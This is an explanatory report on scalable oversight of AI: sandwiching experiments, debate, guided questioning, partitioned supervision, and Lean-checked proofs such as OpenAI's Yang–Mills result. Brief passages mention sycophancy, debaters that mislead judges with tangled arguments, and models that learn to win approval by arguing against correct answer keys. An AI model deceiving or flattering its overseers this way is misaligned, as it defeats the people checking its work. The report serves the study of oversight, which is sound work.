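This is only one case, though, and OpenAI drew the lesson after it knew the outcome. Testers may also have felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out well. If they have doubts before 60% of bad updates and 50% of good ones, their doubts barely raise the odds that an update is bad, but if the rate for good updates is only 10%, their doubts make those odds six times as high.

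OpenAI has since promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user tests look good and the only evidence is a tester's impression. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, which would let it measure what had been a vague worry. For worries it still can't measure, the company could record each expert tester's verdict before every launch, compare it with what happened afterwards, and give more weight to testers whose doubts had usually been justified.

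## Supervising work beyond the rater's own skill

Testing and weighting raters helps only if some of them can judge the output. A company may receive a proof that its best mathematician would need months to follow, or may ask a customer who has never programmed to approve a finished website. It can then help people judge more than they could alone, or find a check that doesn't depend on their judgment. Researchers call the search for such methods *scalable oversight*.

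### Sandwiching

These aids are hard to test because nobody can tell whether they helped without knowing whether the output is right. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, suggested practising on tasks where a model is "sandwiched" between people who know less than it does and people who know more. Samuel Bowman and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic turned the idea into an experiment in 2022.

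Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, describe the three roles. A non-expert uses the aid to get good work out of the model. The model is capable of the task but may not do what the person wants. An expert takes no part in the work and grades the result afterwards. Researchers can then calculate how much the aid achieved:

share of the gap closed = (aided score − unaided score) / (expert score − unaided score)

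The best-known measurement of the unaided gap comes from GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. Specialists wrote the questions, and others in the same field answered 65% correctly. Outsiders with expertise in a different field answered 34% correctly, although they spent more than half an hour per question on average and could search the web. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. The writers earned bonuses for questions that specialists could answer and outsiders couldn't, so the gap on ordinary questions is probably smaller. An aid that raised the outsiders' score to 50% would close (50 − 34)/(65 − 34), or 52%, of the gap.

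GPT-4 scored 39% at the time, between the two groups. OpenAI's o1 overtook the specialists in 2024, and by the end of 2025 the leading models were correctly answering more than 90% of the questions in the most widely used subset, so GPQA scores now barely distinguish the best models.

This also changes what a sandwiching experiment has to show. An outsider who copied every answer from a model that was right 92% of the time would score 92%, which by the formula closes 187% of the gap, without supervising anything. Researchers working with such a strong model need to compare aided people with the model alone, or count how many of the model's wrong answers those people reject. Bowman's group compared aided people with the model alone and found that participants who answered difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable model did substantially better than either the model or the participants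 did alone.

### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. Suppose one debater says that a company may deduct a certain expense from its taxes, and the other points to the clause that forbids it. A novice judge would not have known to look for that clause but may be able to read it. The judge only has to follow the argument to a point they can check, without solving the whole problem.

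Akbir Khan and colleagues reported encouraging results in 2024. Their human judges answered questions about a story they couldn't see, while the debaters could read it and quote from it. A tool marked which quotations were genuine. The judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. But these judges lacked the text rather than the skill to understand it, and almost anyone can assess a quotation from a story.

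Debate has a weaker record when nothing is hidden from the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments and finds mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not help judges. In later work without a hidden text, judges who saw a debate did not consistently beat judges who answered directly. A 2026 study found a benefit only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

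Two newer experiments tested people on claims about the real world. Both compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer, whether or not it is right. Consultancy resembles ordinary rating, where a person sees one persuasive output and no objections to it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19. About 64% of the mainstream judges started with the right answer under both methods. Debate turned 8.6% of all their sessions from right to wrong (about 13% of those who started right), and consultancy turned 22.9% (about 36%). Debate helped sceptical judges less, although it reduced their overconfidence.

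Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). About half of the judges began with a false general belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. Each judge chose between the statements before and after reading the arguments.

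| Human judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, one judge | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, weighted vote of several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement in the first row is statistically significant, but the final score is still low. The percentages fit a group of 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. If all 92 had tossed a coin, between 37 and 55 would usually have been right. The debate therefore corrected some false beliefs without clearly making the judges better than chance. These judges also started lower than the consultancy group, and the difference between the two groups' final scores could easily be luck. The third row is even weaker evidence, because Carro and colleagues describe it as a benefit that carries over to related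 questions, but their own statistical test showed no evidence of a change.

The weighted vote looks more promising, and judges who were very confident after a debate were more often right. A developer could use both results by pooling several judges' votes and sending doubtful cases to a specialist. Replacing the human judges with weaker AI models is riskier. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%. The drop may be due to chance.

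Debate assumes that the debaters know the right answer, the dispute can reach a point the judge can check, and the judge's mistakes don't consistently favour one side. A dishonest debater can undermine the second assumption with an argument so tangled that its opponent can't isolate the flaw in time. The third becomes less safe when developers train the debaters to win. Carro and colleagues didn't train theirs, so their experiment can't show how judges would do against models that had learned to mislead raters.

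### Guided questioning

Debate usually begins once there is an answer. On a long project, the model may by then have spent hours building something the user never wanted. Zhou and colleagues tried to help earlier, while a non-expert was still explaining what a new website should do.

Their system starts from a short request, such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform", and divides the project into a tree of smaller decisions. At each one, the user selects or ranks a few options, or answers "don't care" or "don't know". The system then records the user's preferences and revises the rest of the tree. At the end, a model turns the preferences into a requirements document, the kind of detailed plan a professional team would give its programmers.

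For the main test, the researchers prepared 37 such documents based on real websites and treated each as a user's hidden requirements. The score was the share of those requirements that the finished document met.

| Model writing the document | No conversation | Free conversation | Guided questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 50% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 57% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46% | 36% | 55% |

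The paper's headline improvement of 54% is the relative rise from 36% to 55% in the last row. Free conversation had made Gemini worse, so guided questions improved its score by only 19% compared with no conversation. Claude gained 2 percentage points on the same comparison. The benefit did carry over to working websites. An AI judge rated sites built from the guided documents as meeting 66% of the requirements, compared with 34% for sites built without any conversation.

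However, another model, DeepSeek-R1, played the non-expert users in this table. Its instructions included the secret requirements, so it always had something definite to compare the options with. A real customer may have no opinion about half of the options until the site is running. The researchers also hired one real non-expert for ten cases, and the documents improved as that person answered more questions. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how well other people would do.

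Guided questioning assumes that people can recognise what they want in a small choice, and that the right small choices add up to a good whole. A shop owner can decide whether customers may pay in instalments, but may answer "don't know" when asked how the site should store card numbers, leaving that decision to the model. The finished document can then match the owner's wishes and still describe an unsafe site. Zhou and colleagues warn that the method can build on an early misunderstanding, and that it isn't intended for safety-critical work.

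They also trained the questioning model with a penalty for each "don't care", on the theory that good questions concern things the user cares about. This raised the average score from 52.7% to 53.6%. Adding rewards based on the secret requirements, which stood in for an expert's grades, raised it to 55.9%. The non-expert's reactions helped a little, but most of the gain came from the rewards based on the secret requirements.

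### Partitioned supervision

A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the problem isn't heart disease. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) use such judgments to measure a model's accuracy on questions that no single specialist could answer.

Each question has K possible answers, and each answer belongs to a different specialist's field. For every question, the organiser picks one specialist at random and asks whether the correct answer is in that person's field. If the specialist says yes, the organiser knows the correct answer. Otherwise, the organiser can rule out one wrong answer, and each wrong answer was equally likely to be ruled out because the choice of specialist was random.

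Let A be the model's accuracy, and let r be the share of these rulings that hit the model's own answer. When the model is right, a correct ruling can't hit its answer. When the model is wrong, which happens in a share 1 − A of cases, it has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong answers, and the ruling has a 1 in K − 1 chance of landing on that one. So

r = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

and therefore

A = 1 − (K − 1) × r

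Suppose a model assigns 250 patients to one of five medical fields, and a randomly chosen specialist says whether each patient belongs in their field. On average, the answer will be yes for 50 patients and no for 200, and nobody has to work out what was wrong with those 200. If 10 of the 200 "no" answers rule out the field the model chose, then r, the share that contradict the model, is 5%, and the model's accuracy is 1 − 4 × 0.05, or 80%.

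The estimate is less precise than one based on known correct answers, because most rulings miss a wrong answer. Yin and colleagues show that the variance of the estimate from n rulings is (A + K − 2)(1 − A)/n. In the example, the margin of error is about ±12 percentage points, compared with ±5.5 if the organiser had known the correct answer for all 200 cases. Matching that precision would take 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many cases, which in the example is 4.75 times as many, or 950 rulings. The organiser can recover some precision by combining the rulings with the 50 confirmed answers.

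Estimates based on ruling out wrong answers become less precise as the number of fields grows. When Yin and colleagues had a model sort Japanese financial reports into 16 industries, they estimated its accuracy at 19% using ordinary labels and 11% using only these rulings, with a standard deviation of 16 points for the second estimate. A larger test reduced the standard deviation to 6 points. No specialists took part in any of these experiments. The researchers generated the rulings from known answers, so the results confirm the mathematics but don't show how reliably specialists would rule answers out.

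A few mistakes by specialists could considerably distort a model's estimated accuracy. Suppose they wrongly reject 10% of the cases that belong to their field. Five of the 50 patients who should have produced a yes now produce a no, and the model was right about four of them. The specialists then reject the model's answer in 14 of their 205 "no" rulings, and its estimated accuracy drops from 80% to 73%, though the model hasn't changed.

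Choosing the specialist at random matters even more. A hospital would normally send a patient with chest pain to the cardiologist, not to a random specialist. The specialists would then tend to rule out the most tempting wrong answer, which is also the one a model is likely to give. If all the model's mistakes were of that kind, the specialists would rule out its answer 20% of the time, and the formula would give an accuracy of 20% instead of the true 80%.

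The method also needs questions with a fixed list of answers. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended work can be put in this form, for example when a service fails and each engineering team can only rule out a fault in its own component. Even then, the method produces an overall score rather than a verdict on each output, so a hospital could use it to learn how often a model is wrong but not whether it is wrong about a particular patient.

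### Checks that replace judgment

Some work can be checked without a more skilled judge. Running the payments program from the earlier example on a full year of real payments would expose its fault, and researchers can carry out an idea instead of guessing whether it will work. But someone still has to decide what to run and what to measure.

Mathematics has the most thorough check of this kind. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write a theorem and its proof so precisely that a computer can verify every step. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use the language, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Three of the papers, none with Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error.

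A verified proof shows that the formal theorem follows from its definitions, but a person still has to check that the formal theorem is the one the paper announces. The post gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem. Someone might write in Lean that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for n of 3 or more. Lean will accept this as a well-formed statement, but it is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would be noticed because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made the theorem too easy would be more dangerous, because the computer would accept the proof.

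For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a novice who read only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that a computer had checked the paper's main theorem.

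A mathematician who knows Lean can usually read the formal statement easily, but some statements rest on many definitions. The company Axiom recently produced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The statement depends on definitions in about 5,600 lines of AI-written code, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. Running the check can also be difficult. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the author's computer ran out of memory before verifying them. Lean itself has also had a bug that affected its soundness, its guarantee against accepting false proofs.

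### The Yang–Mills committee

OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory shows how much can be left to judgment after a computer has checked every step. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had used it for decades, but nobody had proved that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had proved this, with a Lean proof and a 1,147-page written version, as Lausson reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (2026). Five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, agreed to examine it.

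Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The committee did not concentrate on the logic. In early November, Douglas and colleagues were comparing the proof's definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the Lean version with the written one.

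They found that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. As a simpler example, suppose someone promises a prime number above a million and proves that there is an odd number above a million. The proof is valid, but the number might not be prime. The committee devised stronger tests, which OpenAI's construction passed. A novice could have confirmed that the original proof compiled, but could not have known that it fell short of the claim or what further tests were needed.

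The committee also judged that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work that the construction builds on. Lean can't detect this, because a proof is equally valid whoever had the idea. The same problem appeared in October, when First Proof (2026) had 30 experts grade anonymous AI solutions to ten research problems in mathematics. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the problems, but the reviewers found its citations adequate in only four of its ten solutions. A more elaborate system built on the same model solved nine and cited prior work adequately in seven.

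The committee also had to decide when to publish. It held back the proof while it worked, which angered many mathematicians. Lausson (2026), in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*, reported that the committee released a first part on 10 November. On 25 November, the committee released everything else it had, marking each item as unassessed. Douglas and colleagues still think a short, fixed delay is useful, because readers can then learn what a result does and doesn't establish as soon as they see it. But they concluded that physicists as a whole should set this policy, rather than the group that applies it.

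Lean greatly reduced what the experts had to check, but it did not make them unnecessary. Instead of having to search more than a thousand pages for a false step, the committee could focus on the definitions, the strength of the theorem and the credit due to others, which require knowledge of the field.

### When the experts are wrong

Sandwiching depends on the experts who grade the final result, and they can be wrong too. Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, collected 50 research problems with no published solutions, each of which would take a leading specialist about a day to solve. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90% of them at the first grading.

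Raju and a colleague then gave the model the human solutions and asked it to explain where it had gone wrong. It replied that several of the human solutions were mistaken. *数学已被AI攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), an article in the Chinese science publication 果壳, reports that the model's score rose to 49 out of 50 after the physicists checked again. Most of the model's apparent errors were therefore errors in the answer key.

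Published tests can have the same fault. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) describes an audit in which physicists at Yale re-graded models' answers to leading physics benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol's official score on the physics questions in one benchmark was 47%. The auditors found broken evaluations and concluded that the best models were already close to the maximum score on leading benchmarks.

A faulty key can make a good aid look bad. If four of 50 answers in the key are wrong, a non-expert who reaches the right answer every time with the aid's help will score 92%, while someone who shares the experts' four mistakes and makes no others will score 100%. Researchers who kept the highest-scoring aid would then choose the one that best reproduces the experts' errors, and a developer who trained a model on those grades would teach it the same errors.

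Raju's experience suggests finding such mistakes by asking the model to defend every answer that conflicts with the key. This works, as debate can, because an error may be easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. But a model that has learned to win approval may also argue persuasively against a correct key, so the experts have to work through the disputed step themselves instead of judging how convincing the objection sounds.

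Raju does not plan a second set of problems. He thinks physicists have already handed over the hardest well-defined calculations people can do, and that anything harder is an open research question. Nobody has an answer key for those questions, so researchers can't run a sandwiching experiment on them. They can only test an aid on questions experts can answer, then assume it will work as well on questions experts can't.
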